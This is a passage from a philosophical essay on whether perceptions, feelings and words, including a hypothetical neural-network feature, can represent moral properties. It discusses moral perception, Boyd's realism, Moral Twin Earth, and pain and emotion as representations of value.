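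Of these examples, anger resembles wrongness least, since most people who think we see anger also think that it makes people scowl and shout. Silence is closer, but we can break a silence by ringing a bell, and the listener's experience will change even though nearly everything else in the room stays the same. So in a clear sense, her experience depends on the silence. We can't do anything similar with wrongness, because removing it means changing the act.

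Affordances are the most promising comparison, because they depend on a thing's other properties much as wrongness does. But we find out about affordances when we act. If a cup looks easy to pick up but is glued to the table, we discover the mistake as soon as we pull. So Millikan, for instance, could say that the experience represents the condition that has to hold for reaching out to succeed. If wrongness is inert, it can't affect how well the onlooker's attempt to stop the youths turns out, so we can't identify the content of her experience in the same way.

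Still, Werner needs only one example to refute the strict condition, and affordances may well provide it. A defender of the condition can insist that we see only the cup's size and shape and judge that we could pick it up. But she would need to argue for this substantial claim about perception without assuming that inert properties are imperceptible.

Werner replaces the strict condition with a weaker one. If F is part of the content of an experience, then either F or some property or set of properties G that "perceptually grounds" F must at least partly cause the experience. G perceptually grounds F if we perceive F on the basis of G, as we perceive a table on the basis of edges and shades of brown. Norma's experience can satisfy this condition because the flames and the cat's distress help to cause it and she perceives the badness on the basis of them.

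### Perception or trained judgement?

Even if Norma's experience could represent badness, a separate argument is needed to show that it does. Werner offers one by comparing people who respond differently to the same scene. Someone with normal empathy is moved when she sees a father hug his child, but someone who understands other people's emotions without sharing them isn't. Werner thinks the best explanation is that only the first person's experience represents the hug as good.

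Väyrynen discusses a similar pair, Norma and Alex, who both see the cat burning. Alex knows that the cat is suffering and works out that what the youths are doing is bad, but he feels no revulsion. Väyrynen agrees that the two have different overall experiences, but an overall experience can have several parts, as when someone hears strange noises in a dark forest and feels afraid. He thinks the badness enters Norma's experience outside the perceptual part, through a quick, habitual transition in thought. What she sees engages her existing moral beliefs and emotional habits, and the act strikes her as bad without her noticing that she has drawn on them.

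He supports this with a version of Harman's proton example. Marie, an experienced physicist, sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, and it strikes her at once that a proton has gone by. Her response is reliable and effortless, and it feels different from a novice's careful reasoning. Most of us would say that she has become very good at judging when a proton has passed, not that her visual experience now represents protons. Väyrynen thinks we can say the same about Norma.

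His explanation also covers more cases. A photograph of a child living on the street can strike us as showing something bad, and so can a description of someone pushing a man off a footbridge, or a hit-and-run that we only imagine. These responses seem to come from the same ability as Norma's, but in the last two cases there is nothing to see. A defender of moral perception has to posit one ability for scenes we witness and another for the rest, whereas Väyrynen needs only one. He also notes that we check moral impressions differently from visual ones. We take a closer look if we suspect that a barn is only a façade, but if we suspect that an act isn't as bad as it seems, we usually consider it from another point of view or try to think of a relevant fact we have missed.

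One reply is that moral impressions can resist our beliefs in the way that visual illusions do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines continue to look unequal even after we have measured them and found them equal. Likewise, a utilitarian who had convinced herself that burning the cat was justified might still be unable to stop it from striking her as wrong. Väyrynen answers that emotional habits are also hard to change, so his account predicts the same resistance. Audi, responding to earlier criticisms by Väyrynen, says that we may need background beliefs in order to have moral concepts, but it doesn't follow that those beliefs cause or justify each moral perception. That is true, but it only shows that moral perception remains possible, and Väyrynen's explanation is simpler.

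Väyrynen's account also fits feature W better than moral perception does, because W responds to written descriptions. But the dispute matters less for content than it might seem, because Väyrynen is asking how our overall experiences represent moral properties and explicitly takes it for granted that they do. If Norma's trained judgement is about badness, something has to explain why, and the comparison with Marie makes this look harder. Protons leave trails, and those trails are part of why physicists came to think about protons. A judgement can therefore be about something its maker never perceives, provided it is connected to that thing in some other way, but inert badness lacks the connection that protons have.

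### Does moral perception rely on principles that nobody perceives?

Faraci (2015), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, grants that moral perception exists and asks whether it could be the source of all our moral knowledge. In his main example, a bus cuts off a car carrying Norm and Vera, and Norm sees that Vera is angry by seeing her scowl. According to Faraci, this gives Norm knowledge only if he already knows that Vera's scowls are related to anger. He thinks the same holds whenever a perception of one thing is based on an experience of another.

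Faraci argues that moral perceptions rest on non-moral experiences. He improves on Sturgeon's test by imagining a mechanical cat and a hologram of a fire, which remove the wrongness but keep the appearances. The onlooker would presumably still have the impression of seeing something wrong. So her impression depends on how things look, and it gives her knowledge only if she already knows a principle connecting what she sees with wrongness, such as that torturing cats is wrong.

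Faraci then asks how she learned the principle. Perhaps she saw cats being tortured several times and each time perceived that it was wrong. But those perceptions would have depended on a further principle, such as that causing suffering is wrong, and we can ask how she learned that one. Unless this goes on forever, she must know some moral principle without having learned it by perception.

Faraci allows that the onlooker might not need a principle to get from suffering to wrongness. An experience of a bus may simply be an experience of certain shapes and colours, which we can think of either as a bus or as shapes and colours. In that case we don't need a principle to get from one to the other, and the same would be true if some experiences of suffering were also experiences of wrongness. Faraci doubts that they are, because people can witness suffering without any impression that it is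 wrong. Even if they were, this wouldn't help a non-naturalist much, because she would still have to explain why the experience was about wrongness at all.

Werner replied to Faraci in 2018, in *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge*, by distinguishing two kinds of background knowledge. Requiring perceivers to be able to state what they know is too strong, because hardly anyone can state the theory that would take them from shapes and colours to the conclusion that there is a chair in the room. Werner thinks it is enough for a perceiver to have information, below the level of belief, that reliably leads her from the shapes and colours to that conclusion. Faraci had partly anticipated this reply. He thinks that whatever makes a perception reliable must in some sense be available to the perceiver, or she will be like a clairvoyant who is always right but has no idea why.

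Werner's reply is plausible as an account of how people know that there are chairs, but when applied to content it assumes what we want to explain. A network could easily have the kind of information he describes, in the form of connections that activate W whenever the text describes an act of cruelty. But whether those connections link cruelty to wrongness or to suffering for no benefit depends on which of the two W represents.

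Crow goes further than Faraci and argues that accounts of moral perception tacitly rely on a priori justification, the kind that doesn't rest on experience. If the onlooker infers that the act is wrong, she needs a principle, and it would be circular to say that moral perception justifies her belief in it. If her moral beliefs shape how the scene looks to her, as some defenders of moral perception suggest, then the experience can't justify more than those beliefs do. And if she simply recognises the act as wrong, as a park ranger recognises a maple, she has to match it against a stored belief or memory, and we can ask what justifies that.

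That leaves Audi's felt sense of injustice, which doesn't need a prior belief. Crow objects that a feeling so faint, and so dependent on what else we see, is hard to tell apart from a rational intuition. Suppose we watch Jones read the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. We "see" that he doesn't know what time it is, but many philosophers would say that this insight is a priori, even though we had it while looking at a clock. Audi, replying to a similar objection from Robert Cowan, says that people can be sensitive to the features that make an act wrong without grasping any principle that links those features to its wrongness. A child may be upset that a sick boy gets medicine and a sick girl doesn't, before she has the concept of injustice. This seems right about children, but the fewer concepts a child has, the less reason there is to say that she is upset about injustice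 as such rather than about the girl not getting medicine.

Crow's other criticism bears more directly on content. He says that when we feel the roundness of a tomato, our perceptual system reproduces something in the input, rather like a photocopier, but when we perceive wrongness, it has to add something that isn't in the input. If it added rightness whenever we saw someone torture a baby, our moral perceptions would be mistaken, so the system has to follow true moral principles for them to be accurate. Crow complains that defenders of moral perception don't explain how it does this.

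They reply that ordinary perception also adds things. We experience a tomato as having a back, although only the front reflects light into our eyes. Crow leaves open whether this case really differs from the moral one, but there is good reason to think it does. The back of a tomato has effects when we turn the tomato round or bite into it, and over a lifetime of handling solid objects we could learn to expect them to have backs. These effects also help explain why the addition is about the back of the tomato and not something else. If wrongness is inert, it has no such effects, so nobody has learned to expect it in this way.

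### Werner's footnote

If Werner is right to reject the strict condition, then the first premise of the argument is false as it stands, since it covers experiences along with every other state. A property's inertness would no longer be enough to show that no state represents it. But the weak condition is only a necessary one, so we can't use it to determine which properties a state does represent. Suppose again that every wrong act displeases a god who never does anything about it. If someone's experience represented this displeasure on the basis of the flames and the cat's cries, it would satisfy the weak condition too, but that gives us no reason to think that anyone's experience does represent it.

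Perceptual grounding doesn't help either. Saying that the flames and cries perceptually ground the badness means that Norma perceives the badness on the basis of them. We can't establish this without first establishing that her experience represents badness, so we can't use it to explain why it does.

Werner acknowledges the gap in a footnote. He says that a moral realist needs to show that experience can in principle represent non-causal properties, but also needs a theory of what gives an experience its content, and that this theory must not require a causal connection. He doesn't try to provide one there and refers readers to other work, including his own theory of reference.

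The gap also affects his account of knowledge. Werner considers the objection that our moral perceptions might be reliable only by coincidence. He illustrates it with ghost hunters who use an electromagnetic field meter, whose accuracy about fields doesn't make it a good guide to ghosts. He answers that badness helps to explain why we have representations of badness, because on many theories of content, whatever makes a state represent a property also guarantees some explanatory connection between the two. His defence of moral knowledge therefore depends on a theory of content that he hasn't yet given. He also admits that his own theory of reference may not be able to fill the gap, because it explains content partly in terms of an epistemic relation, and the explanation might therefore be circular.

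## If value is a natural property, which one does a state represent?

A naturalist can use causal theories of content without modifying them. If the wrongness of burning the cat is a natural property, such as causing suffering for no benefit, it can have effects, and the onlooker's horror may be one of them. On this view, the argument's second premise is false, and her thought can be about wrongness in the same way that other thoughts are about dogs.

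Naturalism has other advantages. A naturalist who agrees with Jackson that wrongness and the long disjunction of natural descriptions are one property doesn't have to explain why a state represents one rather than the other. Golub adds in *Normative reference as a normative question* that naturalism trivially explains supervenience, because if value is a natural property, things that share all their natural properties also share their value. Naturalism may also explain why moral beliefs are reliable, since moral facts could help to cause them.

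But the onlooker's thought has many natural causes, and a naturalist has to say which of them it is about.

### Boyd's account of "good"

Richard Boyd gives the best-known answer in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), which extends the causal theory of reference from scientific words to moral ones. Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon all studied or worked at Cornell University, so philosophers call their view Cornell realism.

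On Boyd's general theory of reference, a term refers to a property, roughly, if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. People can recognise gold in easy cases, pass on true beliefs about it, and defer to chemists when unsure, so Boyd says that gold regulates the use of the word "gold". The theory allows for a lot of error, because reference depends on how people correct their beliefs over time, not on what prompts any one belief. Newton's followers, for example, were talking about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time.

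Boyd then proposes a property for "good" to refer to. Some properties occur together because each promotes the others, or because an underlying mechanism sustains them all. Boyd calls such a group a homeostatic property cluster, and health is one of his examples. Nobody can define health by listing necessary and sufficient conditions, some borderline cases have no right answer, and we rely on medicine to find out what belongs in the cluster. Boyd thinks goodness is similar. People need love and friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and physical recreation. Meeting one of these needs in moderation tends to help people meet the others, and mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold the cluster together. For Boyd, an action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or supports the mechanisms that unify them.

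Finally, Boyd argues that this cluster regulates our use of "good". Evolution makes it unsurprising that people recognise many of their own and others' needs, and ideas about what is good have changed as people learned more about those needs. Translators also identify the moral words of an unfamiliar language by looking for the ones its speakers use to discuss human goods and harms.

The doctrine of the divine right of kings looks like a counterexample, since the interests of kings and aristocrats shaped what people said about that right. Boyd accepts that they had this influence, but argues that the doctrine was useful to kings only because talk of rights was often enough connected with everyone else's needs. That is plausible, but it shows only that human needs had some influence. If the interests of the powerful also had a steady influence, we need to know how much a property must regulate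 the use of a term for the term to refer to it, and Boyd doesn't say precisely. He admits that his defence relies on optimistic assumptions about how well human goods fit together.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons have argued since 1991 that causal regulation doesn't determine what moral words refer to. They adapted Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different chemical that looks and tastes like H2O. Most philosophers agree that "water" refers to H2O when we use it and to XYZ when our twins use it. If one of us says "That's water" about a glass of H2O and a twin says "That isn't water", the two don't really disagree.

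On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "right" much as we do. They use it to decide what to do, usually try to do what they call right, and feel guilty when they don't. But suppose that a consequentialist property, such as maximising overall happiness, regulates our use of the word, while a Kantian property, such as following a principle that everyone could adopt, regulates theirs. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, illustrate this with a dictator who will shoot ten prisoners unless you shoot one of them. An Earthling says that shooting one is right, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it isn't.

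The Earthling and the visitor seem to disagree about the shooting. But on Boyd's theory, the Earthling has said that it maximises happiness and the visitor has said that it doesn't follow a principle everyone could adopt, and both statements may be true. Their dispute would be like one between two people, one of whom uses "bank" for a financial institution and the other for the side of a river. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the theory is wrong about moral words.

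In *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Freiman (2014) says that the argument, if it succeeds, threatens Boyd's view and every other naturalist form of moral realism that gives moral words reasonably definite referents. Others think some forms escape. Elliott and Isserow, for example, argue that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for analytic naturalism, the view that the meanings of moral words determine which natural properties they pick out.

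### Would the two communities go on disagreeing?

Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that the objection overlooks Boyd's requirement that what people say tends to become truer. Suppose both communities keep reasoning about what is right, without bias or bad luck, and their views converge. Then the same property probably regulates both words, and Boyd can agree that the communities were disagreeing about that property all along.

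If the two communities' views never converge, the reason may be that the word plays a different role in each, or that one community began with too few true beliefs or uses unreliable methods of reasoning. Väyrynen argues that in each case it is no longer obvious that the two words refer to the same thing. Horgan and Timmons need this to be obvious, because their argument rests on an intuition about the case.

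This reply works well when the two communities already agree about most particular acts. Golub thinks it fails when they agree about very little. He imagines a community whose moral code is devoted to preserving honour and eliminating impurity. Its moral words guide action and criticism as ours do, but few of its judgements come close to the truth about happiness or about principles everyone could adopt. Boyd's theory then implies that its moral words refer to something other than what ours refer to, or to nothing. Golub has a strong intuition that this community disagrees with us, but he recognises that Boyd's defenders may not share it.

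A naturalist could say that a single functional property, such as promoting social cohesion, regulates the moral words of every community, and that different natural properties fulfil this function in different places. Golub objects that preserving honour would then really be right in the honour community, which makes moral truth too dependent on local practice. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) argues that the original problem also arises for this reply. It might, since we could imagine two communities whose moral words respond to different functions.

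Golub also doubts that we can apply Boyd's requirement without already knowing which moral beliefs are true. Boyd thinks alien linguists with no moral commitments could work out what "good" refers to. In principle, they could check whether what people call good increasingly meets human needs, then run the same check for happiness or honour, without deciding whether any of these is worth pursuing. Golub's doubt is more serious for Boyd's claim that the right referent is the one that best explains a community's practical achievements, because it is hard to say what counts as a moral achievement without making a moral judgement.

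### Testing the intuition

Jorn Sonderholm argued that our intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended their argument against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. There is also some experimental evidence, but most of it concerns the assumptions around the intuition.

Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, tested whether English speakers consistently treat natural-kind words as rigid, that is, as referring to the same kind in every possible situation. He found less consistency than he thinks Horgan and Timmons need. This weakens the contrast between "right" and "water", but people could be inconsistent about water and still all agree that the Earthling and the visitor disagree about what is right.

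*It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* (2023) reports two preregistered studies that bear more directly on that disagreement. The researchers asked ordinary English speakers about a case in which two people's intentions clash but their beliefs don't, much as a couple might know all the same facts but intend to drive their only car to different places. Participants described this as a disagreement. So the Earthling and the visitor might disagree because one intends to permit the shooting and the other to prevent it, even if their words refer to different properties.

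A different reason for caution comes from *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright 2019), which reports a survey in which most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. If ordinary speakers think this, they may see two people as disagreeing about what is right without taking both to be describing one objective property.

However, some versions of the objection involve only one person. Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* describes people who keep their moral beliefs while recognising that these may not match the facts that supposedly fix their content. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* describes a man, Simon, who is moved from Earth to a planet where a different property regulates the word "ought". Suppose Simon remembers thinking on Earth that he ought to visit his mother, and now thinks that he ought to help his neighbour.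 He concludes that there have been two things he ought to do. If his new surroundings have given him a second concept, he has made the same kind of mistake as someone who confuses two senses of "bank", and he can't discover it by reflecting on his own thoughts.

Evidence about how people use the word "disagree" can't answer this version. But the paper adapts it from Paul Boghossian's example of a man who moves between Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth and makes the same mistake about water. A naturalist can therefore say that moral thoughts face no greater problem than thoughts about water. This reply is reasonable unless we think that the practical role of a moral concept fixes what it refers to, as Horgan and Timmons's argument encourages us to think.

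A naturalist can also accept that the two communities are talking about different things. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson asks in a similar case why a lack of disagreement should show that the two groups aren't both stating mind-independent truths. It doesn't show that, because if Earthlings and their twins refer to different natural properties, each group can be right or wrong about its own. But then neither group can criticise the other by saying "You are wrong about what is right", and many people find that hard to accept.

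### Brink's revision

Besides disagreement, Brink worried about a problem he credits to John G. Bennett. If a moral word refers to whatever its first users named with it, we should settle moral disputes by studying the word's history rather than by moral reasoning. This objection counts against a theory that simply copies the usual account of names. It isn't fair to Boyd's theory, which depends on how a property continues to regulate a word's use rather than on its first use.

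Brogaard and Slote explain that Brink changed the theory in response. He proposed that people who make moral judgements share an intention to pick out whatever properties matter in justifying actions, characters and institutions to one another. The Earthling and the visitor have different views about which properties these are, but they are answering the same question.

To identify the property, Brink imagines a person revising her general principles and her particular judgements in light of each other until they fit together, a state he calls dialectical equilibrium. A natural property regulates her use of "right" if, in that state, whether she called an act right would depend on whether she believed it had that property. Brink thinks we can approach this equilibrium but not fully reach it.

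Brogaard and Slote argue that this commits Brink to saying that an act is right if and only if such a person would believe it is right. They regard this as a form of anti-realism because it ties moral truth to what someone would believe in ideal conditions. They also argue that moral explanations need words such as "person" in a morally loaded sense, and that cultures differ about who counts as a person in this sense.

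The charge of anti-realism seems too quick. Suppose that in equilibrium she would call an act right only if she believed it maximised happiness. Her idealised beliefs would then help to determine what "right" refers to, but not whether shooting the prisoner maximises happiness, just as people decided how long a metre is but not how tall Everest is.

Brink's revision has a different weakness as a theory of content. It assumes that some states already have evaluative content, because it relies on an intention to find properties that justify actions and on beliefs about what is right. Suikkanen, following David Lewis, makes a similar point about appeals to speakers' intentions, which don't explain how those intentions came to be about the relevant properties. Brink may be right about how people with moral beliefs should settle a dispute, but his theory can't explain how a brain state or network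 feature first came to represent anything moral.

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's version has the same limitation. According to Golub, Sayre-McCord holds that a moral word refers to a natural kind that regulates the word's use and that the best moral theory identifies as important. We could use this view to interpret W if we had the best moral theory, but Golub argues that the view doesn't yet explain how we could disagree with people whose moral code differs radically from ours.

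### Many properties on one causal path

Even if everyone on Earth and Moral Twin Earth agreed about morality, a naturalist would still have to explain why a moral word refers to one of its causes and not the others. Philosophers call this the qua problem (Latin for "as"), because the same thing can affect us as a dog, as an animal or as a brown shape. Suikkanen thinks it refutes every purely causal theory of moral reference.

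He points out that a property causes someone to use a word only as part of a chain, with other properties before and after it. Suppose a naturalist says that "bad" refers to suffering, and three events lead someone to say "That's bad".

| Event | Earlier in the chain | Suffering | Later in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fight | A punch | A man's pain | A scream |
| A famine | A drought | A village's hunger | A newspaper report |
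| An abandonment | A parent's departure | A child's distress | The child's tears |

Suffering appears in every causal chain, but so does the property of being a scream in the fight, a drought in the famine or tears in the abandonment. We can construct endless such properties by choosing one link from each chain. If a causal connection with the word is enough to make suffering its referent, each of these strange properties qualifies equally well.

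Boyd's requirement helps a little, because we take back the word "bad" if we learn that a scream came from an actor. What we say therefore tends to become truer of suffering than of screams in general. But we can construct a narrower disjunction of only those screams, droughts and tears that belong to chains containing real suffering. Whatever we learn about suffering will also make our use of "bad" fit that disjunction better.

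Boyd could answer that suffering explains our use of "bad" and the disjunction doesn't. Suikkanen replies that suffering gives the better explanation only because it is less artificial. A naturalist who relies on that difference assumes that words refer more easily to properties that mark real similarities between things. This assumption is known as reference magnetism, and the relation it describes isn't causal.

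Suikkanen argues convincingly that naturalists and non-naturalists need the same non-causal help to explain what moral words refer to, but goes too far in concluding that naturalism therefore has no advantage here. A naturalist can use causation to narrow the candidates to properties on the causal chain, then use something else to choose between them. If non-natural wrongness is causally inert, it isn't on the chain, so a non-naturalist has to give up the causal condition altogether.

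### Suffering or rule-breaking?

The feature W responds to descriptions of wrongful acts, and the natural property it represents could plausibly be causing suffering or breaking a rule that the community accepts. Assault, fraud and burning cats usually do both. But ending an unhappy marriage can cause suffering without breaking any rule, and someone who secretly eats a forbidden food breaks a rule without making anyone suffer.

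An experimenter can separate these two properties, though she couldn't separate non-natural wrongness from its base. She can describe a theft, add either that the owner never noticed or that the community has no rule against taking things, and see whether W becomes less active.

Suppose she tests W on the same 1,000 descriptions early and late in the network's training, with these invented results.

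| Kind of act | Number | W active, early | W active, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes suffering and breaks a rule | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Only breaks a rule | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Only causes suffering | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 450 | 0 | 0 |

If W represents rule-breaking, it is accurate for all 1,000 descriptions early in training and for 980 later. If it represents causing suffering, it is accurate for 900 early and 920 later. Rule-breaking is still the better match, but the difference has shrunk from 100 descriptions to 60.

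If we treat each activation of W as a claim about the act, Boyd's theory appears to favour suffering as the property W represents, because on his theory a term refers to the property that claims using it tend to become truer of. But he also requires that a term give us significant access to the property it refers to "and not to other kinds", and W gives good access to both candidate properties.

Boyd, following Hartry Field, allows that a term can partially denote each of two properties when both are strong candidates for what it denotes. He suggests this for a world in which human goods form two stable clusters that can't be combined. Väyrynen mentions the same possibility for two communities that develop incompatible ways of achieving human flourishing. If W partially denotes both suffering and rule-breaking, it is accurate when active for an assault and inaccurate when active for a harmless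 walk. For the unhappy marriage or the forbidden meal, there may be no fact about whether W is accurate.

Boyd's theory is less helpful once training ends and W no longer changes. People continue to argue about what is good, so it makes sense to ask how their use of the word will develop. We could ask how W would change with more training, but that might depend on the text. More text about religious law might make W track rule-breaking more closely, while more text about medicine might make it track suffering more closely. The theory gives us no basis for choosing which text to consider.

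Boyd also says little about wrongness. He gives an account of goodness and treats obligation and justice as notions derived from it, but he doesn't work out the details. So even if his theory settled which natural property W represents, a naturalist would still have to show that this property is wrongness.

### Has the state represented anything as bad?

A non-naturalist will object to this whole approach on the grounds that if W tracks suffering, it represents suffering but doesn't represent it as bad. Hambly and Yeo, in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, describe the difference in a way that even a naturalist may accept. Calling an action right represents it as worth choosing and worthy of approval, while saying that it maximises happiness attributes a property that may make it right. Someone could judge that an action maximises happiness without judging that it is right,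 even if all and only right actions maximise happiness.

Naturalists answer that this confuses concepts with properties. The concepts of wrongness and of causing suffering for no benefit could be two ways of thinking about one property, as the concepts of water and H2O are. Golub notes that naturalists can accept that evaluative concepts have a special role in guiding action and can't be defined in purely natural terms.

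If the naturalist is right, W could represent wrongness without the network having the concept of wrongness. Boyd goes further and says that a non-human system could understand the facts about goodness and be completely indifferent to them when choosing how to act.

This answers the objection, but it makes wrongness rather easy to represent. If wrongness is the property of causing suffering for no benefit, then any state that represents that property represents wrongness, including a state in a machine that only counts injured animals. A naturalist can accept this, just as we accept that an H2O detector detects water even if it has no use for water. The machine still lacks a state that counts against doing what caused the injuries.

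Some philosophers think that the distinction between concepts and properties can't save naturalism. As Hambly and Yeo report, Zhao argues that it is a non-negotiable part of our moral thinking that moral properties aren't identical to descriptive ones. Nothing without supernatural powers is a witch, whatever caused people to use the word, and Zhao thinks that "right" similarly can't refer to a natural property. Naturalists will doubt that ordinary speakers are so firmly committed to a metaphysical claim. Even if they are, "right" may refer to nothing, like "witch", and a non-naturalist would still have to explain how it could refer to a non-natural property.

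The naturalist still has to show that wrongness and her chosen natural property are identical. Hambly and Yeo argue that we can't establish such an identity just by finding out which property regulates a moral word. Before we accept that a natural property makes acts right, we normally check whether it is morally relevant, for instance by considering particular cases, and a theory of reference lets us skip that check. Similarly, if experiments showed that W represents breaking an accepted rule, we shouldn't conclude that breaking accepted rules makes an act wrong. It would be at least as reasonable to conclude that W doesn't represent wrongness.

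## Do pleasure, pain and emotion represent natural value?

The cat in Harman's example has no moral beliefs, but the fire hurts it. Pain, fear and pleasure are simpler than moral thoughts, but they also seem to present things as good or bad. Several philosophers argue that these feelings get their content roughly as causal and informational theories describe, by tracking a natural property such as harm. If they are right, a state can have evaluative content without depending on moral words or concepts.

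### Pain and harm

Pain has a sensory part, which locates a disturbance in the body, and an affective part, which makes it unpleasant. One can occur without the other. People who take morphine after an injury often report that they still feel the pain but don't mind it. The sensory part plausibly represents a cut or a burn, but it is less obvious what the unpleasantness represents.

Brian Cutter and Michael Tye proposed in 2011 that pain represents badness. On their account, which Martínez quotes in *Tye's new take on pain*, a person A's pain represents that there is a bodily disturbance of a certain type in a certain place, and that it "is bad for A to degree x". The degree explains why a burn hurts more than a pinprick. By "bad for A", Cutter and Tye mean that the disturbance is apt to harm A, and something harms a person if it hinders her body, or one of its systems, from performing its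 functions. A deep cut in the foot is bad for her because it stops her from walking on that foot.

Their theory of content resembles Stampe's, with optimal conditions in place of normal ones. In optimal conditions, a person is in a state if and only if, and because, what it represents is true. These conditions are those that natural selection, or a similar process during a person's development, designed the system to operate in. Outside them, the state can be mistaken. Someone on morphine may not feel a serious cut as bad, and someone else may feel pain when nothing has damaged her body.

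Martínez doubts that this theory can separate the two parts of pain. We evolved to detect cuts because cuts were usually harmful, so in optimal conditions a cut is both a disturbance and bad for the person. He can't see how a pain could represent the cut correctly but its badness incorrectly. Cutter and Tye could answer that optimal conditions only determine what each part represents, and that morphine may later disrupt one part and not the other. But if cuts and harm go together in optimal conditions, only the word "because" in the theory can explain why the unpleasantness represents the harm and not the cut.

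In the discussion of Martínez's post, Adam Pautz argued that pain occurs "because" of the cut rather than because of its harmfulness. Suppose a certain kind of lesion is usually slightly harmful and causes mild pain. If dangerous bacteria get into one such lesion, it becomes much more likely to do serious harm, but at first it hurts no more than before. So this particular pain is explained by the lesion, not by its harmfulness. The harmfulness of such lesions in general explains why the species evolved to respond to them with pain. Pautz compares a device that beeps at red things in a place where red things happen to be radioactive. It beeps because things are red, even though people may have built it to avoid radiation.

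Martínez accepted this point, and it is a serious problem for Cutter and Tye, who need harm to explain individual pains. It is less serious for theories like Millikan's or Dretske's later one, because the harmfulness of lesions helps explain why pain has its role.

### Feeling and adaptive value

Bodily harm also seems too narrow to be what unpleasantness represents in general. It hurts to be shunned by friends or to see one's child injured, though neither damages one's own body. Kozuch (2018) uses such cases against Cutter and Tye in *No Pain, No Gain (in Darwinian Fitness)*. He proposes that good and bad feelings represent how events affect fitness, which is roughly a creature's chances of passing on its genes. Being excluded from a group lowers those chances, and so does an injury to a child who shares one's genes.

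Peter Carruthers defends a similar view. In *Valence and Value* (2018), he discusses the theory that valence, the positive or negative quality of a feeling, represents value. He argues in *On Valence* (2023) that this value is adaptive value. The brain appraises what a person perceives, remembers or imagines, and this produces valence. Natural selection has fixed how the brain appraises some things, such as food during hunger or damage to the body's tissues, and the brain learns to appraise others. Someone who eats a chicken salad and is sick in the night may be disgusted by chicken for weeks. If a virus made her sick, her disgust is mistaken, because it represents harmless food as bad for her.

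Carruthers argues that any viable informational or teleosemantic theory gives valence this content. Valence carries information about adaptive value, which explains why it came to guide choice and learning. For example, if an apple tastes better than a person expected, her brain raises the value it has stored for eating apples. Such learning is useful only because the taste is a reasonable guide to what apples do for her. She doesn't have to be conscious of these signals. *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) classifies the reward signals that the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar and fat as unconscious pleasure.

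Kozuch explains how natural selection could make the strength of a feeling match what is at stake. Suppose one animal feels mild pain when a thorn scratches it and another feels agony. The second animal will stay out of a thicket even when it is starving and there is food on the other side. Selection will favour animals whose pain is roughly in proportion to the threat.

On Kozuch's theory, a feeling represents the average effect of events of a type. Sex often produces no offspring, but on average it contributes a great deal to fitness. Averages also help with Pautz's infected lesion, since one infection makes almost no difference to how harmful such lesions are on average. But using averages makes it harder to say when a feeling is mistaken. If a particular lesion is harmless, the pain it causes is still accurate, because most lesions of that kind do some harm. The average also depends on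 how we classify the event. The infected lesion is both a small lesion, which is usually a minor threat, and an infected one, which is a greater threat. Kozuch would need to say which type the pain represents.

### Fear and danger

Someone who meets a bear will probably have a racing heart and tense muscles. William James thought that her fear is her perception of such changes. In *Gut Reactions*, Prinz (2004) largely agrees, but denies that fear is about the body. Following Dretske, he holds that a state represents whatever evolution or learning has "set up" the state to be "set off" by. Fear responds to danger by way of bodily changes such as a racing heart, and we have it because it helps us deal with danger. Knowing about our pulse wouldn't help much with that. Prinz therefore concludes that fear represents danger.

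Prinz uses the example of a radar detector in a car. No part of its beep means "police" or "radar", but the beep represents police radar because the device is for detecting police radar. Fear can similarly represent danger in a creature that has no concept of danger.

Prinz thinks sadness represents loss. Loss, like danger, is a natural property that doesn't depend on our noticing it. Radiation was dangerous before anyone knew about it. A person can lose only what she values, but if her pet turtle has died, she has suffered a loss even before she finds out. Sadness can therefore misrepresent loss, since alcohol, music or even making a sad face can cause it in someone who has lost nothing.

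For the body to play this part, different emotions need to involve different bodily changes. Levenson, Ekman and Friesen tested this in 1990 by asking people to make the facial expressions associated with six emotions. Their heart rates rose more with anger, fear and sadness than with disgust, and their fingers warmed more with anger than with fear. Each emotion had its own pattern of changes, though no single measurement was enough to identify an emotion. Prinz acknowledges that the study didn't cover emotions such as shame and jealousy, which may not have distinctive patterns.

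Pautz's objection also applies to fear. A harmless snake can be just as frightening as a venomous one, so the snake's appearance seems to explain the fear in both cases. Prinz has a better answer than Cutter and Tye, since he distinguishes what we detect from the features we use to detect it. We recognise dogs by their fur and barking, but our thoughts are about dogs. Prinz still needs dangers to cause fear reliably, but not to explain every instance of it.

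### Does unpleasantness describe or command?

Imperativists think that unpleasantness is a command and not a description. Martínez argues in *Pain as Reasons* that pain commands a person to do something about the state of her body. In *Valence*, Barlassina (2021) summarises a version he developed with Max Khan Hayward, in which the command is about the experience itself. A pleasant experience has the content "More of me!" and an unpleasant one "Less of me!" Commands can't be true or false, so if imperativists are right, unpleasantness doesn't represent badness, and there is no need to find a property for it to track.

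The main argument for imperativism is that pain motivates us in a way that information often doesn't. A patient can learn from an X-ray that her foot is damaged and feel no urge to treat it. *Killing the messenger* raises a related problem about painkillers for theories on which the character of pain depends on what it represents. If pain is only a report about the body, taking an aspirin that leaves the body as it was seems as irrational as killing a messenger for bringing bad news. Barlassina can reply that pain has the content "Less of me!", a command that taking the aspirin satisfies.

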